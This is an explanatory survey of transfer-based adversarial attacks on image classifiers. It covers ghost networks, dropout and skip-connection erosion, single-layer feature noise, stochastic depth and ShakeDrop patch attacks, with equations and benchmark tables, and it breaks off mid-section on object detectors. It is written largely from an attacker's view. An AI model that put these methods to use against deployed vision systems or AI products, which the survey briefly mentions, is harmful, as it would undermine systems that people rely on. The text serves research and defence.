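# Virtual surrogate ensembles: attacking many perturbed copies of one neural network

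## What is a virtual surrogate, and why would an attacker want many?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The altered image looks the same as the original to a person. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that one made to fool a particular network also fools others that the attacker has never examined. Attackers who cannot inspect their target therefore work on a stand-in, or surrogate, and they do better with several surrogates than with one. A virtual surrogate is an extra surrogate that the attacker makes by perturbing a network they already have, which takes less computation than training a new one.

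The change to the image has a direction and a size, and the direction matters more. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that random noise causes far fewer errors than an adversarial change, even when the noise is much larger. A perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size. In most of the experiments below, it applies to each pixel value separately (the "L∞ norm"), so on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 16 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by at most 16. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 because people see changes up to that size as slight noise, if they see them at all. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) still uses 16.

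The surrogate is the network that the attacker has full access to, including its weights. The target is the network that the attacker wants to fool but whose weights they lack. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that this rate can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two networks, the dataset and other factors.

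### How an example overfits its surrogate

Let J(x, y) be the surrogate's loss, a number that measures how badly its output for image x fits the correct label y. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step of size ε. Its iterative version, I-FGSM, takes several small steps:

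$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\,\}$$

Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips it to within ε of its original value. Ten steps with α = ε/10 is a common choice.

Taking more steps strengthens an attack on the surrogate but weakens it on other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) made adversarial examples on the image classifier Inception-v3. A single step fooled Inception-v3 on 72.3% of images and the related Inception-v4 on 28.2%. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on every image, but Inception-v4 on only 22.8%. Dong and colleagues describe this as overfitting. An overfitted model has learned quirks of its training data along with the general pattern, and an example fitted to one network over ten greedy steps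 similarly exploits quirks of that network.

Their remedy, MI-FGSM, adds momentum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\,\}$$

Here g is a running total of past gradients, each scaled to the same size so that one unusual gradient has little effect on the total. The decay factor μ is usually 1, which weights all past steps equally. With momentum, the success rate on Inception-v4 rose to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled Inception-v3 every time. The steadier direction may help by carrying the example past poor local maxima. Dong and colleagues also mention that steadier steps may travel further, producing a larger total change within the same per-pixel budget.

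Wang and colleagues find the same order in 2026 with a ResNet-50 as surrogate. Their rates, in percent, include one target of a quite different design, the vision transformer ViT:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

### From one surrogate to several

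If making an adversarial example resembles training, then the surrogates are the training data, and the standard remedy for overfitting is to add more of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) had already tried using several surrogates in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took five classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet), treated each in turn as the target, and optimised 100 images against the averaged output probabilities of the other four.

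With four surrogates, the held-out network classified at most 6% of the altered images correctly, which is a transfer rate of at least 94%. With one surrogate, its accuracy was between 5% and 39%, depending on the pair of networks, and the images were visibly more distorted (a root-mean-square change of about 23 pixel values, against 17). Each percentage point represents one image, so small differences mean little. The gain was clearer for targeted attacks, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. Images made with one surrogate produced the chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time, compared with 11% to 46% for images made with four.

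Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks at the same image were almost perpendicular, yet their plots around one image showed that the boundaries of the networks' correct-label regions lay close together. VGG-16's region had a small hole of misclassified points that no other network shared. An attack on VGG-16 alone can end in that hole, but adding three ResNets as targets forces the attack to continue until it fools them too.

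Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turn the training analogy into a theorem. They treat a network's weights θ as a random draw from the distribution that training produces. The attacker would like to maximise the expected loss over that whole distribution, but can only compute the average over N surrogates:

$$L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,[\ell(f(\theta; x), y)], \qquad L_E(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(\theta_i; x), y)$$

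An example falls short of the most transferable one within the budget by at most twice the largest gap between these two quantities. Yao and colleagues bound the gap by two terms, both of which shrink roughly as 1/√N for the simple feed-forward networks they work out in full. One of the terms also grows with the statistical dependence among the surrogates' weights, which is a concern for anyone who plans to make all the surrogates from one network.

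In experiments, attacks transfer more often as surrogates are added, with diminishing returns. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran MI-FGSM against eight targets, four of them defended. The average transfer rate rose from 72.6% with four surrogates to 93.2% with twenty. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report success rates above 90% on proprietary systems such as GPT-4o after increasing the number of surrogates.

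### What many models cost

Yang and colleagues needed five times as much computing time and memory to use twenty surrogates as to use four. An attacker can avoid this increase by using only some of the models at each step. When they drew four of the twenty at random for each step, the transfer rate was 88.4%, with the computing time and memory of four. In a smaller test, adding a fourth model that took turns with three others raised the average rate from 30.8% to 35.1%, and using all four at every step added only another 0.1 points. These results suggest that the number of different models used over the whole attack is what matters.

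The attacker still has to get the models, and training them takes a lot of computation. According to *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020), training one ResNet-50 takes 130 passes through the ImageNet training images, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and every further network takes as many again. Yang and colleagues object that many trained models are free to download, which is true for ImageNet. The objection is weaker when nobody has published models for the target's task, or when the attacker knows the target's architecture and wants many networks of that kind, since few of the twenty downloaded models share a design.

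Virtual surrogates address this second problem. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) introduced the word "virtual" in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* for networks that the attacker generates on the fly from one trained base network, without training or storing them. Later methods also include variants that need a little further training. In every case the attacker perturbs one set of trained weights and can switch to a new variant at each step, so the attack takes about as much computation as an attack on the base network alone.

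### Where to perturb a network

An attacker can alter the network in three places: the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes an image), the layers or the paths between them, and the weights.

Dropout is the usual tool for activations. It began as a training technique. At each training step a layer's activations x are multiplied by a random mask r of zeros and ones,

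$$y = r * x, \qquad r \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p),$$

so that each unit survives with probability p and the network cannot lean too heavily on any one of them. After training, the mask normally goes and the layer multiplies its activations by p to keep their average size. An attacker can put random masks back in, and every new mask gives a slightly different network.

Layers and paths are easiest to disturb in residual networks such as ResNet-50. Their building block, the residual block, computes

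$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, W_l).$$

The input x_l takes two routes, one through the layers F with weights W_l and one through the skip connection, which carries it forward unchanged. Because the block only adds a correction to its input, signals and gradients can still get through when an attacker rescales one route or removes F.

Trained weights tolerate small changes if they lie in a flat region, where such changes barely alter the loss. An attacker can then add random noise to the weights, or train them a little further, and still have a working classifier. In a sharp region, the same noise ruins the network. The loss can also be flat around an input. If the target's loss surface is shifted slightly from the surrogate's, an adversarial example on a broad plateau of high loss should still fool the target, while one on a narrow peak may not. Wang and colleagues list flat optima for inputs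 among the factors that tend to improve transfer.

### Same architecture or another

Transferring an attack to a target with the surrogate's architecture but different weights is a different problem from transferring it to a target with another architecture. In the first case, if the attacker also knows the training data and settings, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in training, mainly in the starting weights and the order of the data. In the second case, the attacker also does not know how the target computes its output from its weights.

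Gubri and colleagues measured transfer rates using one ResNet-50 as the surrogate and I-FGSM as the attack. The transfer rate was 47.8% on another ResNet-50, 32.3% on the closely related ResNeXt-50, 23.4% on DenseNet-121 and 12.8% on EfficientNet-B0. Similar architecture does not always give such a clear advantage. In the 2016 experiments of Liu and colleagues, examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than examples made on the deeper ResNets did, though with only 100 images and much heavier distortion. Variants of one network keep its architecture, or something close to it, so one would expect them to help most against targets of the same architecture. Help against other designs would be more surprising, and more useful to an attacker who knows nothing about the target.

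### Accurate, and different

Li and colleagues want each surrogate in an ensemble to have a low error rate on ordinary images and to differ from the other members. A network that classifies badly has boundaries in the wrong places, so pushing an image across them reveals little about how the target will classify it. The surrogates need to differ because an exact copy of one adds no information.

The theory of Yao and colleagues has a similar pair of terms. For squared-error loss, the shortfall in transfer equals a constant minus both the loss of the networks' average prediction on the example and the variance of their predictions around that average. So an attacker should want networks that the example fools badly and that disagree with one another, though Yao and colleagues argue that nobody can maximise both at once. In their tests on small networks, the variance was only about a tenth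 of the loss, which suggests that disagreement contributes less. It may still matter more than its size implies, because dependence among the networks also loosens the theory's bound.

Training a second network from new random weights takes computing time, but it produces a network that differs from the first and is about as accurate. A perturbed copy gets all its accuracy from the base network, and the only way to make it different is to damage what the base network learned. At zero perturbation strength, all the copies are identical. As the strength increases, they differ more from one another and become less accurate, until they are useless.

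Li and colleagues chose the perturbation strength by hand, raising it until accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by about 10%. With a ResNet-50 as the base and MI-FGSM as the attack, the average transfer rate fell from 29.4% for the intact network to 17.4% for a single perturbed variant. Using ten variants, one per step, raised it to 39.4% with almost the same amount of computation as attacking the intact network.

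## How do dropout and skip-connection erosion turn one network into many?

Li and colleagues call the variants in that experiment ghost networks. They make them by erosion, which randomly perturbs a trained network while the attack runs. Erosion leaves the weights unchanged and alters only the signal passing through them. In a network without skip connections, such as Inception-v3, it sets a few randomly chosen activations to zero. In a residual network, such as ResNet-50, it slightly strengthens or weakens the signal that each skip connection passes on.

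Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph that Inception-v3 labels "Angora" (a breed of rabbit) with 91% confidence. When the photograph is perturbed by an attack on an intact ResNet-50, Inception-v3 still labels it correctly, with 82% confidence. When it is perturbed by an attack on ghosts of the same ResNet-50, Inception-v3 labels it a strainer, with 77% confidence.

### Random masks in every block

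Write f_l for the function that takes the activations x_l to the next layer, so that x_{l+1} = f_l(x_l). Dropout erosion replaces it with

$$g_l(x_l) = f_l\!\left(\frac{r_l * x_l}{1-\Lambda}\right), \qquad r_l \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-\Lambda).$$

The mask r_l contains a zero or a one for each activation, and Λ, the "magnitude of erosion", is the probability of a zero. The network is intact at Λ = 0, and the mask zeroes almost every activation as Λ approaches 1.

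Dividing by 1 − Λ keeps the average size of the activations the same. Each layer's weights were trained on inputs of a certain size, and a mask that removes a share Λ of the activations would otherwise shrink their average by that share. Ordinary dropout makes this correction after training. An attacker starts with a network trained without masks in most of its layers, so they have to make the correction while the masks are on.

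For Inception-v3, Li and colleagues set Λ to 0.006, so each activation has a 0.6% chance of being set to zero and otherwise grows by 0.6%. Its average stays the same, and its standard deviation is about 8% of its size. This is a mild disturbance in any one layer, but every block gets its own mask, and the errors from early blocks pass through all the later ones. The gradient is a product with one masked factor per layer, so the same Λ changes a deep network more than a shallow one. An activation that the mask sets to zero on the forward pass also carries no gradient on the backward pass, so it doesn't affect how the attack changes the image at that step.

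Many classifiers already include a dropout layer, usually near the output, and an attacker could leave it switched on to create variants. Li and colleagues report that this did not help examples transfer in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. One likely reason is that masks near the output leave the earlier layers unchanged, so all the variants would detect the same edges, textures and shapes and differ only in which of the final features they use. Li and colleagues therefore put a mask in every block, so that the ghosts differ at every level of processing.

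Each new set of masks makes a different ghost network. The masks contain a random bit for every activation they cover, so the number of possible ghost networks is practically unlimited.

### Random scaling of the skip connections

A residual block normally adds its correction F(x_l, W_l) to an unchanged copy of its input. Skip erosion rescales that copy:

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l x_l + F(x_l, W_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda].$$

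Here Λ is half the width of the range from which the attacker draws λ_l. Li and colleagues use Λ = 0.22 for ResNet-50, so each λ lies between 0.78 and 1.22. Each block gets one λ, which multiplies all its input activations. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, so a ghost of it depends on only 16 random numbers, far fewer than a ghost made with dropout masks.

Designers of residual networks have a good reason not to rescale the skip connection. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), He and colleagues analyzed networks in which every block multiplies its skip by a factor other than 1. Because these factors multiply across blocks, the skip signal grows exponentially with depth if they are all above 1. If they are all below 1, the signal fades and the gradient has to travel through the weight layers instead. *Transforming Rank* (2026) restates the argument and adds that rescaling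 the residual branch, F, cannot compensate, because the path made up only of skips never passes through F. Over 16 blocks, a constant factor of 0.78 would shrink the skip signal to about 2% of its size, and a constant factor of 1.22 would enlarge it 24 times.

Ghost networks mostly escape this problem, for two reasons. The base network learns with ordinary skips, and the attacker brings in the random factors only afterwards. The factors also average 1, so those above 1 tend to offset those below it. The offsetting is imperfect, as the output of a whole stack of blocks shows:

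$$x_L = \Big(\prod_{i=l}^{L-1}\lambda_i\Big)x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{L-1}\lambda_j\Big)F(x_i, W_i)$$

The first term is the original input, multiplied by every λ on the way. To see how far that product strays from 1 in ResNet-50, treat all 16 blocks as having plain skips. (A few of them really use a learned projection, where the size of the activations changes.) The λs are independent with mean 1, so their product also has mean 1. A single λ has variance Λ²/3, or about 0.016, which is a standard deviation of 0.13. For the product of 16,

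$$\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{\left(1+\tfrac{\Lambda^2}{3}\right)^{16} - 1} = \sqrt{1.0161^{16} - 1} \approx 0.54.$$

A disturbance of 13% per block compounds to 54% over the whole network. The product has a skewed distribution with a median near 0.88, and it lies between roughly 0.5 and 1.5 in about two thirds of ghosts.

Erosion matters because it changes the balance between blocks. The correction from the first block passes through 15 later skips and is multiplied by a random factor at each, while the correction from the last block passes through none. Some ghosts therefore rely more on the early blocks and others more on the late ones. Each block also receives an input that differs from the one it was trained on, so the corrections themselves change. Changing only the overall size of the gradient would make no difference to the attack, because I-FGSM and MI-FGSM use only signs when they change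 the pixels, and MI-FGSM also rescales each gradient before adding it to the total.

### How strong to make the erosion

To apply their rule of a drop of about 10% in accuracy, Li and colleagues tested each eroded network on the full ImageNet validation set over a range of values for Λ. The rule gave these settings:

| Base network | What erosion perturbs | Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | activations | 0.006 |
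| Inception-v4 | activations | 0.012 |
| ResNet-50 | skip connections | 0.22 |
| ResNet-101 | skip connections | 0.16 |
| ResNet-152 | skip connections | 0.12 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | skip connections | 0.08 |

The 0.006 is the probability of losing an activation and the 0.22 is half the width of a range, so they cannot be compared directly. Expressed as standard deviations, they amount to noise of about 8% per activation for Inception-v3 and 13% per block for ResNet-50, a much smaller gap.

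Among the three ResNets, Λ falls as depth increases, as expected from compounding. ResNet-101 has 33 residual blocks and ResNet-152 has 50. The same calculation as before gives their products standard deviations of 0.57 and 0.52, close to the 0.54 of ResNet-50. The three networks seem to lose about a tenth of their accuracy at the same total disturbance, regardless of the number of blocks. An attacker with another ResNet could use this to make a first guess at Λ.

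The 10% rule is convenient because it requires only labelled images and the attacker's own network, not access to a target. However, it does not guarantee the best transfer rate or measure how much the ghosts differ. Li and colleagues report that ghosts of one ResNet-50 disagree with one another at least as much as separately trained ResNet-50s do.

### A new ghost at every step

With an unlimited supply of ghosts, the bottleneck is the cost of attacking them. In a standard ensemble, the attacker runs every member at every step and combines the results. Li and colleagues instead use each ghost for one step and then discard it, which they call a longitudinal ensemble. With MI-FGSM, the attack runs as follows:

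1. Start from the original image, with the running total of gradients g at zero.
2. Draw new random masks, or new skip factors, to turn the base network into a ghost.
3. Compute the gradient of this ghost's loss at the current image.
4. Scale the gradient and add it to g.
5. Move every pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of g, and clip the result to the budget.
6. Discard the ghost and go back to step 2, until ten steps are complete.

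Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, as in an attack on the intact network. Drawing the random numbers adds almost no computation, and the attacker keeps only one set of weights in memory. A standard ensemble of ten ghosts needs ten forward and ten backward passes per step.

The running total g makes this resemble an ensemble. With the decay factor μ at 1, g combines the gradients of all the ghosts so far, which makes ten by the tenth step. The combination differs from a true average in two ways. The first ghost's gradient influences all ten steps, while the tenth's influences only one. Each ghost also receives a different image, because every step changes the example.

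An attacker can combine the two kinds of ensemble by running several ghosts at each step and replacing them all at the next. Running ten new ghosts at each of ten steps uses a hundred different ghosts, but takes the same computation as reusing ten fixed ones at every step.

### What the ghosts add

Li and colleagues ran five versions of the attack, labelled S1 to S5, on each of six base networks. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and nine targets: the six base networks themselves and three networks that had been through adversarial training, a defence in which the training data include adversarial examples. All nine classified every original image correctly. The attacks took ten steps with a budget of 8, half the usual 16, so the transfer rates are lower than in experiments with the larger budget. Each figure below is an average, in percent, over the eight targets other than the base network,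 with MI-FGSM as the attack:

| | Attacked at each step | Relative computation | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | the intact base network | 1 | 29.4 | 31.3 | 29.6 | 20.0 | 13.7 | 18.4 |
| S2 | one ghost, the same throughout | 1 | 17.4 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| S3 | one new ghost | 1 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 38.0 | 26.8 | 17.6 | 22.4 |
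| S4 | ten ghosts, the same throughout | 10 | 44.5 | 43.2 | 41.9 | 30.4 | 17.9 | 25.6 |
| S5 | ten new ghosts | 10 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 64.9 | 33.3 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

Comparing S2 with S3 best isolates the effect of changing the ghost from step to step, which is their only difference. Both attack equally eroded networks and use the same amount of computation. For ResNet-50, changing the ghost raises the transfer rate by 22 points, which more than makes up for the 12 points lost by eroding the network.

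S3 and S4 both use ten ghosts, but S4 attacks all ten at every step, which takes ten times the computation and adds only 5.1 points. S5 uses a hundred ghosts with the same computation as S4 and adds another 6.1 points. So at this stage, adding more ghosts helps at least as much as attacking each one more often. Yang and colleagues similarly found that drawing a few downloaded models at random for each step gave most of the benefit of using them all.

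Without momentum, the five versions rank in the same order for ResNet-50: 8.4% for a single ghost, 16.3% for the intact network, and then 23.4%, 28.8% and 35.9%. Compared with I-FGSM on the intact network, attacking ten ghosts in sequence adds 7.1 points and momentum adds 13.1. Using both adds 23.1, slightly more than the sum of the two gains. This may be because momentum's running total preserves gradient information from earlier ghosts, which plain I-FGSM keeps only in the image itself.

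The ResNet-152 figures fit the pattern less neatly. Going from S4 to S5 raises the rate by 23 points with momentum and by 34.5 points without it (from 25.6% to 60.1%). The same change raises the rate for ResNet-101, a close relative, by 8.2 and 6.0 points, respectively. The experiment's design doesn't explain this difference, so the S5 result for ResNet-152 deserves less weight than the others.

### Why Inception-v3 gains less

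On Inception-v3, using ten ghosts in sequence raises the transfer rate from 13.7% to 17.6%, so more than four in five attacks still fail. The gain is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 10 for ResNet-50. Much of the difference comes from Inception-v3's lower starting point, since the proportional gains are closer, at 28% and 34%.

When the attack used one fixed ghost, the two networks that Li and colleagues eroded with dropout masks, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, each lost about 60% of their transfer rate. The four eroded through skip connections lost between 24% and 41%, even though Li and colleagues had chosen Λ so that all six lost about the same amount of accuracy. A network can apparently keep most of its accuracy on ordinary images and still become a much worse surrogate, so networks that meet the 10% rule can still lose very different amounts of transfer.

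Using more dropout ghosts improves transfer considerably. With a hundred ghosts, attacks on both Inception networks transfer about twice as often as attacks on the intact networks, and attacks on ResNet-50 transfer 1.7 times as often. Attacking the same ten ghosts at every step does little for Inception-v3 (17.9%, against 17.6% for ten in sequence), so the attack needs new masks rather than more computation on the same ones.

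One possible explanation is that dropout masks make each gradient noisier because they remove connections at random throughout the network, and this noise averages out only over many masks. The experiments cannot settle this because Li and colleagues used dropout only on Inception networks without skips and skip erosion only on residual networks, so the type of erosion and the type of network always changed together. Testing dropout masks on a ResNet-50 would have helped separate their effects.

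Li and colleagues conclude that the number of networks matters a great deal and that training them independently matters less. They then test this claim against separately trained ResNet-50s and, with other architectures, in an ensemble and a competition entry.

### Perturbations that depend on one exact network

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, offer an account of why erosion helps. They divide the change that an attack makes to an image into regions, in their experiments a grid of 16 by 16. Let v(S) be the amount by which the loss rises when the attacker applies the change only in the set of regions S. The interaction between two regions a and b is the average, over different sets S of other regions, of

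$$\big[v(S\cup\{a,b\}) - v(S\cup\{a\})\big] - \big[v(S\cup\{b\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The first bracket is b's contribution when a is present, and the second is b's contribution when a is absent. A positive difference means the two regions contribute more together than they do separately.

Zhang and colleagues argue, with proofs and experiments, that adversarial examples with large interactions tend to transfer less well. They also prove that multi-step attacks generally produce larger interactions than single-step attacks. This fits the results of Dong and colleagues, whose ten-step I-FGSM attack transferred less often than single-step FGSM. Zhang and colleagues prove that twelve methods, including Ghost Networks, reduce these interactions.

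A perturbation might work only when a hundred regions act together in precisely the right way. On a fixed network, ten greedy steps can find such a combination. If the network changes at every step, a combination tuned to one ghost network will often fail on the next, so the attack ends up relying on changes that work more independently of one another. Dropout has a similar purpose in training.

This account covers twelve methods, which limits how much it explains about any one of them. Momentum is one of the twelve, yet Li and colleagues found that ghost networks improve transfer even when the attack already uses momentum. All twelve methods may reduce interactions, but this doesn't explain what random changes to a network add to the other methods.

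### Noise in a single layer

Ghost networks change every block. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, change only one layer, by adding random noise to its output:

$$\hat f^{\,i} = f^{\,i} + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim N(\mu, \sigma)$$

Here f^i is the output of layer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the noise. The method is called FAUG, for feature augmentation, and is combined with MI-FGSM. Like ghost networks, it needs no further training and almost no extra computation. FAUG sets μ to zero because noise with any other mean shifts all the activations in one direction and reduces accuracy more than zero-mean noise does.

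Wang, Yao and colleagues tested eight surrogates, four convolutional networks and four transformers or related designs, each against the other seven, with 1,000 images and a budget of 16. The average transfer rate rose from 52.4% with plain MI-FGSM to 60.0% with noise. It rose from 55.6% to 61.6% for ResNet-50, and from 45.2% to 47.9% for ViT, which benefited least. Their abstract gives a much larger improvement of 26.2 points, but that figure compares FAUG with TI-FGSM, an attack that smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels and did considerably worse than MI-FGSM on the surrogate used, DenseNet-121. On the same surrogate, FAUG's gain over MI-FGSM is 9.8 points.

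The effect of noise depends heavily on which layer it follows. On ResNet-50, noise after the first convolution gave an average rate of 61.9%, while noise after the pooling layer gave 46.6%, which is worse than no noise. On Visformer-S, a hybrid of convolutional network and transformer, the rate ranged from 37.0% to 74.2%, and the best layer was well inside the network. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that early layers of ResNet-50 keep detailed texture and edge information, so noise there acts like many small changes to the image at once.

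The best strength also varied between models: Visformer-S did best at σ = 0.2, while ResNet-50 was still improving at 0.3, the largest value tested. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation. It is awkward for an attacker because they compared layers and strengths by the resulting transfer rates, which someone without access to the target can measure only on substitute targets. The 10% rule for ghost networks avoids this problem, though it has other faults.

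They also tried replacing the Gaussian noise. On ResNet-50, uniform noise did almost as well (61.2%), but dropout in the same layer, with a probability of 0.3, reached only 56.2%, barely above the 55.6% of plain MI-FGSM. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' report that existing dropout layers are not enough, although the layer here was at the other end of the network and only one dropout strength was compared.

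Noise adds less to attacks that already do some averaging. Wang, Yao and colleagues added it to four attacks that were more elaborate, some of which collect gradients from several points around the image at every step. The average gain was 2.0 points. Noise can still help an attacker who already has several trained models. With four convolutional networks as surrogates, adding noise to each one raised the average success rate on the four other networks from 62.3% to 73.9%.

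A different group, Wang and colleagues, included both methods in their 2026 benchmark. The rates below, in percent, are for adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16. The benchmark's ensemble comparison lists four surrogates in its heading, but ResNet-50 was the only network that the ghost attack fooled almost every time, so it was probably the attack's only base network.

| Network attacked | MI-FGSM | Ghost Networks | FAUG |
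|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.1 |
| VGG-16 | 57.9 | 77.4 | 69.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 70.6 | 66.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 51.6 | 56.5 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 18.2 | 26.1 |
| PiT | 22.5 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| Visformer | 26.2 | 41.5 | 47.6 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 9.9 | 45.6 |

Ghost networks and single-layer noise both still improve on MI-FGSM for almost every target. Ghost networks do better on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, while single-layer noise does better on Inception-v3 and all four transformer-type targets. The 9.9% for ghost networks on Swin is far below plain MI-FGSM and inconsistent with their other results, so it may be an error. Even without Swin, single-layer noise has a clear lead on the targets least like ResNet-50, though it is slightly weaker against ResNet-50 itself.

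## What happens when whole layers or paths are dropped or weakened?

Ghost networks and single-layer noise disturb the signal but keep every layer in use. In a residual network, an attacker can also switch off whole blocks, because the skip connections still carry the signal to the output.

The idea comes from a training method called stochastic depth, which Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*. At each training step, a random draw determines which blocks take part. Leaving aside the activation function at the end of each block, the rule is

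$$x_{l+1} = x_l + b_l\,F(x_l, W_l), \qquad b_l \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_l).$$

The block works as usual when b_l is 1 and passes its input on unchanged when b_l is 0. The survival probability p_l falls steadily with depth, to 0.5 at the last block, because later blocks build on the simple features that early ones extract.

With n blocks, each either on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible subnetworks. Three blocks give eight: one with all three blocks, three with two, three with one, and one with none. With survival probabilities of 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2, the complete network comes up 28% of the time (5/6 × 2/3 × 1/2) and the empty one 3% of the time. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks and so 65,536 possible subnetworks, and a sampled subnetwork keeps just under 12 blocks on average.

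All these subnetworks share one set of weights. After training, Huang, Sun and colleagues switch every block back on and multiply each block's correction by p_l, which they interpret as combining all the subnetworks into one. Stochastic depth cut the error rate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, from 6.41% to 5.25%. It did not help on ImageNet, where the error rate was 21.98% with stochastic depth and 21.78% without it.

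An attacker would do the reverse, taking a network trained with all its blocks and dropping some only during the attack. This can work only if an ordinary network still classifies well with blocks missing.

### A residual network as a collection of paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested this directly. Their starting point is that a residual network offers many routes from input to output. Two blocks compute

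$$x_2 = x_0 + F_1(x_0) + F_2\big(x_0 + F_1(x_0)\big),$$

so the signal can skip both blocks, pass through either one, or pass through both. That makes four paths, and n blocks make 2ⁿ. A path differs from a subnetwork, which usually contains many paths. A complete three-block network has eight paths, and switching off one block leaves four.

Removing any one of the 54 blocks in a 110-layer residual network, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, made no noticeable difference to accuracy, except for a modest effect at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced accuracy to chance. A residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results to the CIFAR-10 one, though the resolution-reducing blocks mattered more.

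Removing more blocks increased the error smoothly, from about 6% for the full network to around 20% with 10 of the 54 blocks gone. With 20 gone, the network did badly. If Li and colleagues' rule for ghost networks (a drop of about 10% in accuracy) also suits block removal, an attacker could remove somewhat fewer than ten blocks from this network.

The network tolerates these losses partly because it relies on short paths. Veit and colleagues estimated that almost all the gradient in the 54-block network comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. When d of n blocks go, the share of paths of length k that survive is

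$$\binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Removing 10 of 54 blocks leaves 34% of the paths through 5 blocks, but only 1.5% of those through 17 and 0.04% of those through 27. Removing blocks therefore destroys mostly long paths, which carry little gradient.

Other work partly supports this view. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel residual functions in each block had an error rate of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 6.61% of a 110-layer residual network with as many weights. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) adds that the virtual ensemble gets deeper during training. At first it consists mostly of paths shorter than half the network's depth, and longer paths contribute more later.

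None of these experiments measures whether the subnetworks make different mistakes. A network that hardly changes when it loses a block may keep almost the same weaknesses, so dropping one block at random might produce surrogates that are too alike to help.

Training with stochastic depth made the network only slightly more tolerant of missing blocks, so an attacker gains little by looking for a base network trained that way.

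### Random rescaling of blocks in an object detector

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, use a relative of stochastic depth called ShakeDrop to attack object detectors, which find and label the objects in an image. Instead of changing every pixel slightly, they design a single visible patch that stops detectors from finding the people it covers. ShakeDrop alters each residual block as follows:

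$$x_{l+1} = x_l + (\beta + \alpha - \beta\alpha)\,F(x_l, W_l), \qquad \beta \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.5), \quad \alpha \sim U(0, 2).$$

If β is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the block is intact. If β is 0, the bracket equals α, and the block's correction is multiplied by a random number between 0 and 2. So ShakeDrop weakens or strengthens blocks at random and practically never removes one. The factor averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.41, about three times that of the skip factors in a ghost of ResNet-50. However, ShakeDrop does not change the skip connections, so its effect does not compound along the path made only of skips. The backward pass reuses α but draws a new value in place of β, so a block can be intact in one direction and rescaled in the other.

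Huang, Chen and colleagues made patches using the detector YOLO v5 and tested them on seven others. They measured mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, scaled so that each detector scores 100 on unaltered images and a lower score means a stronger attack.

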